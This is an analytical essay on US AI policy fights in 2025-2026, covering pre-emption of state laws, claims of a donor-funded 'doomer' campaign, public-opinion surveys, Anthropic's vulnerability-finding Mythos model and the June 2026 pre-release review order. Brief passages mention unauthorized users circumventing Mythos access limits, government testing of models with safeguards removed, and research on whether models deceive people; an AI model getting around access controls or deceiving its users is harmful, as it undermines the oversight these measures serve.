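The order had criticized only one state law by name, Colorado's 2024 law on automated decisions. That law covered both deliberate and unintentional discrimination. Elon Musk's xAI sued over the law on April 9, and the Justice Department joined the case on April 24. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, saying that AI models "should not be required to alter truthful output to comply with DEI".

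The government's legal argument was about equal treatment. The Justice Department (2026) said Colorado made companies prevent unintended differences between groups defined by race or sex, but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon said the state was making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". Her colleague Brett Shumate said success in the AI race depended on removing barriers like Colorado's law.

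The complaint about truthful output is strongest when a model's predictions are accurate. If people in one group really do repay loans less often, a lender that equalizes approvals has to act against its own best estimate. The complaint is weaker when the data are misleading. A hiring tool trained on a company's past decisions learns which candidates managers preferred, who may not be the ones who did the job well, so correcting it could make its output more accurate. No court decided which of these descriptions fit Colorado's law.

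Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI during the case, and on May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice. EPIC said the replacement dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". Federal pressure may have contributed to the change, but it was not the only cause. When Polis signed the original law, he asked legislators to revise it, and they postponed it in 2025, before Trump's order.

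On July 1 the FTC proposed a policy under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) pointed out that Colorado had already repealed its law by then. EPIC replied to the FTC that it had no authority to pre-empt state law.

#### Minnesota

The next case was about Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which adds realistic nudity to a picture of a clothed person. The penalty was $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, arguing that the ban also restricted lawful speech, and the Justice Department supported the company, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026).

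On September 4 the judge declined to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He did not decide whether the ban was constitutional. But he found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored the state, Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported. xAI appealed the same day.

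The ban protects adults as well as children, so supporting xAI did not strictly contradict Sacks's promise about child safety. But that support showed that officials would oppose a state AI law that had nothing to do with ideology or distant risks.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan took a narrower approach in Congress. Their June draft would have pre-empted state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose risks, hire outside auditors or report incidents. It would not affect general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, or protections for minors.

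The FRONTIER Act is almost the reverse of Cruz's moratorium. It would replace state laws about the most serious risks with federal ones and leave most other state laws in force, including many that Cruz's allies considered part of a costly patchwork. On November 19 Trahan proposed letting states keep stricter rules on the most serious risks too, with the federal rules as a minimum. That would address fears of weak federal rules but bring back the problem of requirements that vary by state.

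Congress had passed none of these proposals by the end of November 2026. In September, Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Democrats take control of the House in January 2027.

### Did the doomer charge fit these laws?

The most common argument throughout these attempts was the cost of differing state laws, followed closely by competition with China and other rivals. The complaint about "woke" AI was already prominent in June 2025, and it dominated the Colorado case. Talk of fear was much rarer. The clearest examples are Sacks's October post and the leaked draft, followed by his remarks at Davos in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that he warned there of 1,200 state laws, but most of these seem to have been bills. Reason had found fewer than 100 actual laws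 six months earlier, and most bills never pass.

The charge of fear-mongering has some relevance to SB 53, because legislators wrote it partly to prevent catastrophes that have not happened, and an official can reasonably ask whether they exaggerated the danger. But few state AI laws aim to prevent such catastrophes. Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025) lists discrimination, deepfakes and transparency among their main subjects. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) notes that the proposed moratorium could have forced Tennessee to stop enforcing its law on AI in schools.

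A person can support such a law without holding any view about extinction. People can already make fake nude pictures of their classmates, and a regulator can test whether hiring software rejects more women than men with the same qualifications. Both problems would remain even if AI never improved again. Sacks's argument that no rapid take-off had occurred therefore does not weaken the case for Minnesota's ban or Colorado's original law. Officials mostly used other arguments against those laws, such as cost, free speech or equal treatment.

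"Fear-mongering" can also mean exaggerating ordinary harms, which some opponents of pre-emption did. Sanders and Schneier (2025) wrote in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* that AI products were "triggering mass unemployment", which was not happening when the article appeared that December. But this kind of exaggeration has little to do with doomers, and it does not describe conservatives such as Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas. According to The Dallas Express, she welcomed the 99–1 vote as a victory for states that wanted to protect children from AI abuse. Even if Sacks had refuted every forecast of human extinction, that would not have given her or Blackburn a reason to support the moratorium. The child-safety exemption he offered in December addressed their concerns much more directly.

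## Is public worry about AI the work of a few donors?

Conservatives such as Blackburn and Paxton wanted AI laws for reasons that had nothing to do with extinction. In November 2025 Sacks said that a few rich donors had paid for the public's distrust of AI. These donors have spent a great deal on existential risk, and some of the groups they fund work together. But Americans were already unusually wary of AI in 2021, before warnings of extinction became big news, and most of their worries are about other things.

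### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he blamed effective altruist billionaires, who he said had used "propaganda money" to buy a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI.

Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*. She has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. She traces much of their money to a small circle that includes Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee; Vitalik Buterin, creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. She puts their combined spending on existential risk from AI at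 more than $1 billion. She says the largest donor by far is Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving.

Weiss-Blatt explained how she counts in *2023*, an earlier Techdirt article that put the total at half a billion dollars since 2014. She used public donation databases and grants that effective altruist funders had listed on their own websites, so others can check that total. She left out money for nearer-term concerns such as jobs, privacy and disinformation. Her later total is twice as large, and Roytburg reports it without a breakdown by donor or year.

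Neither total measures spending on publicity. The $1 billion includes money to study the risk as well as to campaign about it, and Roytburg notes that Open Philanthropy has funded technical research at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A grant to test whether models deceive people may produce alarming results, but that is not the same as paying for an advertisement.

Sacks's other evidence was the survey he would cite again at Davos, in which 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". The polling company Ipsos interviewed 23,685 adults in 32 countries for the survey in April and May 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Capstick, 2025).

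The Chinese figure is probably too high. Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which covers an earlier round of the survey, warns that its online sample in China was more urban, educated or affluent than the population. More educated respondents were more positive about AI. Across all the countries in that round, 59% of the most educated agreed with the statement, compared with 45% of the least educated. But a difference of that size could explain only part of the 44-point gap between China and the United States.

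Open Philanthropy told Fortune that AI has enormous potential and also poses "some unprecedented risks", and that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing them. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes a prominent blog on effective altruism, replied more directly that most people's fears about AI "are not the ones the billionaires talk about", and gave cheating, bias and job loss as examples. He also said that if some rich people think a risk is serious, that "isn't an argument against it".

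Adelstein is right that the source of the money doesn't show whether the warnings are true. But Sacks also claimed that the money changed what Americans think.

### The money and the groups

Funding for AI safety is concentrated, and nobody in the dispute seriously denies it. According to Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article, Open Philanthropy supplied over 90% of the funds of the Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 statement on extinction. If Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had lost interest in AI, much of the field would have lost its funding.

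Much of this money went to Washington. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) quotes a report that Open Philanthropy had created the Horizon Institute for Public Service and had given tens of millions of dollars to researchers at think tanks such as RAND and the Center for a New American Security. These grants may well have influenced policy, and readers of those think tanks' reports should know about them, but few voters read such reports. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions and had only recently begun paying online creators to reach a wider audience.

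The Inquirer reported that Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic. They may therefore have a financial interest in the success of a company that markets itself as careful. Their opponents, including the technology investors and companies behind Leading the Future, also have money at stake. Sacks has since started his own AI super PAC.

The evidence on coordination is mixed. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026), a review of a documentary about AI, reports that the Future of Life Institute gave the Center for Humane Technology $500,000, partly for "messaging cohesion within the AI X-risk community". That is plainly coordination, though trade associations and unions also try to get their members to say the same thing.

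Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an article in a partisan newsletter, says that Tarbell, an organization funded in significant part by Open Philanthropy, pays the salaries of reporters who cover AI at newsrooms such as NBC News, Bloomberg and *The Guardian*. This arrangement is more troubling because it could carry the donors' concerns to a mass audience. The salaries alone don't show that it did. To show that, someone would need to compare the reporters' stories with those of colleagues on the same beat.

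But the groups on the map disagree about a lot. Some want governments to halt the development of advanced AI, while Open Philanthropy has paid for research at the companies developing it. Adelstein pointed out that the map includes university labs and blogs that use similar language but don't necessarily coordinate, and he called the reality "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks's account. Weiss-Blatt thinks the movement is "top down", except for Stop AI, a small group of volunteers in the San Francisco Bay Area with no rich backers.

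### Opinion before and after 2023

Ipsos asked people about the same statement in late 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The table compares those answers with the ones Sacks cited.

| Country | Agreed in late 2021 | Agreed in spring 2024 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 78% | 83% | +5 |
| Germany | 37% | 47% | +10 |
| Britain | 38% | 46% | +8 |
| Australia | 37% | 44% | +7 |
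| France | 31% | 41% | +10 |
| Canada | 32% | 40% | +8 |
| United States | 35% | 39% | +4 |
| Netherlands | 33% | 36% | +3 |

The gap between China and the United States was 43 points in 2021 and 44 in 2024, and the American figure rose slightly. If a campaign during those years had turned Americans against AI, the gap should have widened much more, and the American figure should probably have fallen.

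Donors had been giving since 2014, so they already had some influence by 2021, but they can't have reached many ordinary people by then. Weiss-Blatt herself says "human extinction from AI" became prominent in 2023, the year of two widely reported open letters and a *Time* cover about the end of humanity.

Opinion in other rich countries also counts against Sacks's theory. In 2024 Canadians were about as skeptical as Americans, and the Dutch were more skeptical, although the donors had concentrated on Washington. American news reaches Canada, so Canada is not a clean comparison, but the same pattern appears well beyond the English-speaking world. In January 2022 the World Economic Forum's *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* had already described a clear divide between high-income and emerging economies. In the 2024 survey, large majorities in Indonesia,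 Thailand and Mexico agreed with the Chinese.

Economic expectations probably explain some of that divide. In 2024, 72% of Chinese respondents expected AI to improve their country's economy, but fewer than 25% of Americans did. Trust in government may matter too. In a survey included in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. People in China may also be reluctant to criticize a technology their government promotes.

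Sacks could point to two facts in his favor. First, American optimism grew by less than half as much as French or German optimism, so the warnings may have held it back, though Dutch optimism grew even less. Second, the average share of people across countries who said AI products made them nervous jumped from 39% in Ipsos's 2022 results to 52% in its 2023 results. The open letters appeared during that period, but so did ChatGPT, which gave millions of people their first conversation with a capable AI. Social Science Research Council's *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2026* (2026), a notice of the latest survey, reports that the Ipsos researchers attribute the rise to ChatGPT and say attitudes have changed little since.

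We can't tell from the timing how much the letters and ChatGPT each contributed to public worry. But 52% of Americans were already nervous about AI in late 2021, before either appeared, compared with 30% of Chinese people.

### What Americans worry about

Jobs come up more often than any other concern. According to Stanford HAI's report, 64% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, while 5% expect more jobs. Among AI experts, 39% expect fewer jobs and 19% expect more. In a 2024 survey by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, 73% of experts but 23% of the public expected AI to have a good effect on how people do their jobs.

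The public also tends to expect slower AI progress than the experts do. In forecasts of AI capabilities, the two groups gave similar answers only 9% of the time. When they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. A successful campaign about "Godlike" AI should have made the public expect faster progress, because people who expect modest progress have less reason to fear a superintelligence.

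Sacks blamed an influence operation for the worry about jobs too. But people also hear warnings of job losses from AI companies, and Amodei has made some of the starkest. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes how hard it is for the companies to explain themselves. If they warn that AI could soon become vastly more powerful, people ask why they are "racing to build it". Workers who hear a chief executive predict that AI will replace people can worry about it without a foundation's prompting.

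Local officials offer another way to check whether a few donors are behind the worry, because they deal with voters' complaints and have little to do with AI research. The share of surveyed US local policymakers who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 55.7% in 2022 to 73.7% in 2023. Capstick thinks ChatGPT played a key role in the increase. But the officials' priorities were ordinary ones. Stricter data privacy rules had 80.4% support, and retraining for the unemployed had 76.2%.

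Still, AI has become very unpopular. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll in which voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their opinion of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency carrying out Trump's deportations. The article lists job loss, cyberattacks and mass surveillance among the public's higher-ranking concerns, and argues that these overlap with the fear of losing control of AI. They can overlap, since a government that uses AI to spy on everyone has taken power from its citizens. But someone may oppose surveillance because they value privacy, without believing that machines will ever take over.

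### Do warnings of extinction work?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group, though it should have done well if donors had frightened the public with talk of extinction. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp and can't relate extinction to their own lives.

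Weiss-Blatt reached a similar conclusion about another study, writing that years of extinction narratives had "failed to resonate with the public", according to Reletter's listing of her newsletter, *AI PANIC*. This undermines Sacks's use of her research, because a message that failed to resonate can't have been the main reason for the public's distrust.

The warnings do have some effect on people who read them. In an experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, more than 10,000 participants read different accounts of AI. Accounts of future catastrophe raised concern, but participants worried more about present harms such as job loss, bias and disinformation, according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. The experiment ensured that participants saw the warnings, whereas most Americans had probably paid little attention to them when Sacks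 wrote his post.

That changed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning. His post had more than 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and a warning by another departing Anthropic researcher in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic among millions of people who had just discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. If a campaign had already persuaded these people by November 2025, they would probably not have been discovering those estimates then.

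Future campaigns may work better, partly because donors are learning from research like this. A funding proposal on the website Manifund described "little grassroots pressure on policymakers" and requested money to test which harms would get people to sign petitions or join groups. Sacks could fairly object to a campaigner who fears extinction but talks about harm to children because that message tests better. Voters would still be worried about something real, but they might not know what they were being asked to support.

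Talk of extinction can also affect a few people strongly even when it has little effect on most. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of reported threats by a co-founder of Stop AI. The group said he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, and it expelled him and warned the police. Weiss-Blatt quotes him as saying that letting OpenAI build superintelligence was equivalent to allowing the murder of everyone on earth. This episode is a better argument for careful language than anything in the opinion surveys, though it doesn't show that the danger he feared is imaginary.

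### Opposition on the right

In May 2026, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters signed an open letter asking the president to make companies submit powerful AI models for testing and approval before release. Trump was then considering a weaker, voluntary order. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the letter as reflecting the MAGA movement's "deep suspicion of Silicon Valley and AI".

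Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that many religious Christians see AI as a kind of "false god". Someone who objects to AI as idolatry might object even more if engineers proved it perfectly safe. Kahn also reports that most Republicans fear what AI will do to jobs, education and children's mental health.

Humans First, which Kahn calls a conservative group, organized the letter. Its slogan is that technology should serve humans, "not replace them". Transformer reports that the group also has a head of its "Left Coalition", so it is trying to recruit beyond Trump's supporters. Many people called doomers also want mandatory testing. But Bannon and his co-signers could have reached that position without them, because anyone who distrusts technology companies has a reason to want someone else to check their products.

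One of the polls on Republican opinion came from an interested party, the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded. The institute released the survey in the same week as the letter. In the survey, 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models for safety before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that pose a national security threat. The second result is less impressive than it looks, since few people would say the government should allow a threat to national security. It is harder to decide which models are threats and how long companies should wait for an answer.

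Surveys by organizations with less at stake also show support for regulation, but with more uncertainty. In one cited by Stanford HAI, 41% of Americans thought federal AI rules would not go far enough, 27% thought they would go too far, and many others were unsure. In all 50 states, concern about too little regulation was more common than concern about too much. In a 2023 survey of local officials, 55.5% of Republicans and 79% of Democrats wanted the government to regulate AI.

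### Opposition to data centers

Kahn writes that many Americans oppose building data centers near them. In May 2026, Fortune reported that a Michigan farm town had voted down plans for a giant OpenAI and Oracle data center, but that construction began weeks later.

Local opposition to data centers is a poor measure of opinion on AI itself. People who use a chatbot every day may still not want a data center next door, and many would object to a warehouse too. But data centers do give people a reason unrelated to extinction to resent AI companies, especially when construction goes ahead after a town has said no.

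Some fears about data centers may be exaggerated. In her review of the documentary, Weiss-Blatt cites a *Washington Post* report that data centers in Maricopa County, Arizona, used about 905 million gallons of water in a year, while the county's golf courses used 29 billion. She criticizes the journalist Karen Hao, who says in the film that people could run out of drinking water. Hao had to correct a water-use figure in her book that was off by a factor of 4,500. But Weiss-Blatt lists Hao among the film's voices on AI ethics, not its doomers.

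## What happened when an AI model alarmed the government itself?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced an AI model that it thought was too dangerous to sell to the public. Sacks had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering six months earlier, and the government was now fighting the company in court over the Pentagon's ban. Ten days after the announcement, Trump's chief of staff and treasury secretary met Amodei at the White House. In June, Trump signed an order that lets federal agencies examine such models before release, if the developer agrees.

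### What Mythos could do

Claude Mythos Preview is a general model that turned out to be extremely good at finding software flaws that attackers could exploit. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company used it to find thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developers, in a few weeks. Every major operating system and web browser had some. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance and wrote many of the programs needed to exploit them.

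Anthropic gave three examples of flaws that developers had already fixed. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. In the third example, Mythos combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

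A company that sells AI benefits when people believe its AI is powerful, and in April outsiders could check the repaired flaws but not the total of "thousands." For many of the unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a text, so that it could later prove it had known the details at the time. A rival's product also made the claim more credible. Kahn reported in May that OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute had both tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it almost as capable as Mythos.

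Anthropic limited the release because the same skill helps attackers and defenders, and developers need time to write fixes and users need time to install them. If everyone had received Mythos on the same day, criminals could have exploited flaws before the fixes were in place. Anthropic also lacked safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous output. It therefore gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use.

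Unauthorized users got around the restriction through an outside vendor that same month, according to a Bloomberg report cited in TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*. By October, Anthropic was offering its strongest models for security work to any qualifying professional who passed its checks.

### The first reactions

Vance was among the first officials to act. A week before the announcement, he and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security companies about how secure their models were and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which cites CNBC. TheWrap reports that a White House briefing on Mythos had made Vance increasingly concerned, and that he held a call in April that also included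 Elon Musk, telling participants, "We all need to work together on this." The two reports may describe the same call or separate ones.

Fourteen months earlier in Paris, Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", but he had also promised to keep adversaries from getting AI that threatened Americans. A model that breaks into banks fits that description. The urgency was new, and so was his willingness to treat the companies' own findings as a reason for the government to act.

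On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned Wall Street leaders to the Treasury to make sure they knew of the danger and were preparing for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026).

On April 17, Bessent joined Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, at her meeting with Amodei. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reports that both sides had agreed not to discuss the Pentagon dispute there. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive" and said it had covered the balance between innovation and safety. One official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's products. Another official thought the company was using a "cyber weapon" to "find friendly ears in the government".

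That second official was repeating Sacks's October charge in a new form, and Mythos clearly did get the government to listen to Anthropic. But it is a poor example of fear-mongering, because the flaws were real and the software's developers fixed them.

The White House then stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, citing national security, according to press accounts that Kahn summarizes. He describes this as a kind of ad hoc licensing for a single model. OpenAI ran a looser access program for GPT-5.5, and the government did not examine that program's expansion as closely. So an administration that rejected licensing was deciding who could use one company's product, without a published rule that the company could challenge.

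#### CAISI's agreements

On May 5, CAISI, the government's AI testing body, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before release. It had also renegotiated its older partnerships to match Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

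Developers often give CAISI a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one, and a criminal who got around the refusals could use that ability in full. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow for classified testing. But Kahn notes that CAISI's staff do not necessarily have access to secret intelligence or the intelligence agencies' advanced hacking expertise. This gap became an argument for giving the testing to someone else.

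### The order Trump did not sign

The day after CAISI's announcement, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, went much further than any official had before. He told Fox Business that the White House was studying an order that would allow AI models to be released only "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug", according to Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medicine off the market until its maker shows that it works and is safe, which is stricter than anything in Biden's order.

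The idea lasted about two days. Wiles responded on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Sacks told the same network that Chinese and other developers would have advanced hacking models within six months whatever American companies did, so the United States should strengthen its computer systems instead, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*. Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) reported that by May 8, officials were planning an order that would not require the government's approval.

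Sacks was right that an American licensing rule would not stop a Chinese developer. But if he was also right about the six months, testing American models early would still have some value, because the tests would show defenders what models from elsewhere would soon be able to do. The Action Plan he signed in 2025 had made the same argument for testing.

#### What the draft said

The draft set out a voluntary review. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, would run a classified test of hacking ability and set the score at which a model became a "covered frontier model". A developer could ask whether its model qualified. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 90 days before wider release, and the developer and the government would choose "trusted partners" to get the model early and repair their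 systems. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that the draft stated that it authorized no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The officials writing it disagreed about who should be in charge. Commerce wanted CAISI to keep leading the testing, while the intelligence agencies wanted to take over the work. Bessent thought Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was moving too slowly to protect banks and infrastructure, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026).

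The companies were also divided. Anthropic and OpenAI favored the voluntary review. Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026) reported in Politico's *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* that some in the industry wanted to cut the 90 days to 14.

#### The calls

On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited technology leaders to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. Sacks had left his post in March, but he had reviewed the order that week, and officials believed he would support it. On Wednesday night he began to raise objections. On Thursday morning he called Trump, "unbeknownst to anybody", a senior White House official told Politico. The White House canceled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their way to Washington.

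Several news organizations reported Sacks's call. Accounts differ on whether Musk and Mark Zuckerberg helped stop the order. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reports that both spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, and the *Washington Post* reported that their calls helped persuade him. Musk wrote that this was "false" and that he had talked to Trump only after the president declined to sign. Meta said the same about Zuckerberg, according to Pigman (2026), in *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Semafor's sources said the industry's campaign worked because it appealed to like-minded officials on Hassett's council and Vance's staff. If so, some of the people closest to the officials who had raised the alarm helped stop the response. Another reason for the delay was that several chief executives could not come at such short notice.

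Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, and he did not want to get in the way of that.

An anonymous source told Axios more bluntly that the order was unnecessary and "just something doomers wanted". Axios did not say whether this person worked in the government, so the remark doesn't show that Trump or any official saw the order that way. The source also said that Trump "just hates regulation", which would explain the decision on its own.

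#### Sacks's objections

Sacks told Trump that companies were already cooperating and that a review before release would slow them down and help China. He feared that the voluntary review would work like a license, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. The *Washington Post* reported that he also worried about delays to even small updates, according to Oninvest's *Billionaires including Musk and Zuckerberg convinced Trump to delay AI executive order* (2026).

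On his podcast that month, he called concerns about Mythos legitimate and said the country needed defenses. But he argued that approvals before release were "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and other companies were already keeping such models from the public. He thought "AI ideologues or doomers" were using Mythos to "create a permanent new infrastructure in Washington".

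His worry about delay was reasonable. At the pace METR measured, the length of tasks AI can complete grows by about three-quarters in 90 days, so a company that waited that long might release a model its rivals had already matched. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, accepted this drawback. They also quoted Neil Chilson, a policy researcher who had counted six model releases in one recent three-month period, more than CAISI might have the staff to review.

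The fear that a voluntary review would become compulsory is harder to assess. The clause against licensing offered little protection, because the next president could revoke it in a day. But a future president who wanted compulsory reviews would not need Trump's order. Biden had already imposed reporting duties under the Defense Production Act of 1950.

Sacks's claim that the companies had already solved the problem was weaker. Anthropic had been careful with Mythos, but nothing required it to be. Sacks himself forecast that other developers would have similar models by the end of the year, and some of those developers might be less careful. Killing the order also left the government involved in these decisions. Officials made private requests to one company at a time, a system that Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Action Plan, called "opaque and essentially lawless."

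### The order of June 2

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the order, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several large AI companies had told the administration that their models would only get more powerful and that it could not put off a decision forever. Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday, June 1, with Sacks on the phone. Trump agreed that night and signed the order the next day.

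Pompilio (2026) noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the order's text was "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. The main change shortened a 90-day period to 30 days. The clause against licensing and the NSA's classified test both stayed. Most of the order concerns the government's own defenses. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives agencies 30 days to strengthen federal networks and to help bodies such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools. It also sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury, which would work with AI companies to find flaws, confirm them and decide which to fix first.

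The order counts the 30-day review back from the date when a developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", though much of the coverage counted it back from public release. If those partners then need several weeks to repair their systems, the public may wait much longer than a month.

Giving the NSA this role also created a problem, because the agency breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, and a model that finds unknown flaws is useful for both. Neither Sacks nor the order's supporters said much about this. The order requires limits on how the government uses a model it receives, but leaves agencies and developers to work out what those limits are.

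#### Why Sacks accepted it

Sacks praised the new order the day Trump signed it. He called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases, according to *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), an article on the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters. He said participants in the discussions had agreed that the order would cover only a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not routine updates to existing models. He also stressed that the order "expressly forbids" licensing.

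The last reason can't explain his change of mind, because the draft he had opposed contained the same clause. The new text also did nothing to stop a future administration from making the review compulsory. The shorter delay and the understanding about minor updates could explain it, since they met two of his objections. He may also have lost the argument, as WIRED called the order a victory for Wiles over his initial resistance.

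Kratsios's science office described the order much as Sacks did, saying the government was not "conducting oversight of all new models" because that would chill free speech and innovation. Anthropic called the order an important step and offered to help carry it out. For a day, both the company and its main critic in Trump's circle praised the order.

The truce did not cover anything stronger. In August, Fortune reported that Sacks had accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers and are known for long queues.

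### The argument about pace

By then the debate had moved beyond hacking. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were worried about AI that builds better AI, which Sacks had said in 2025 was not happening. CBS News reported in *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and other AI leaders said they supported pacing.

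The letter does not fit the view that such warnings come from donor-funded outsiders. Its signers worked on the systems and could lose a lot of money in a slowdown, since many AI company employees hold shares. They could still be wrong, and their employers might gain from a slowdown that also held back rivals.

In September, several AI chief executives also called for a slowdown. Amodei told CBS News that AI's exponential improvement was a "warning sign that we need to slow down", in the words of the headline of *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk backed him. Technology shares fell the following Monday, September 14, and CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* linked the drop to the executives' remarks.

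Sacks, who told CBS News that the fear was "becoming a panic", replied that Anthropic and OpenAI were themselves the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. If they did not want superintelligence, he wrote, the easiest thing was "for you to agree not to build it", as Constantin reported. He opposed suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and questioned whether METR was independent of the companies it evaluates.

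He had found a weakness in the executives' position. People who think a product may be catastrophic have a duty not to build it, whatever the law says, and they rarely explain well why they build it anyway. But his advice was hard to follow, because he told two competitors to make an agreement while refusing them the legal protection it might need.

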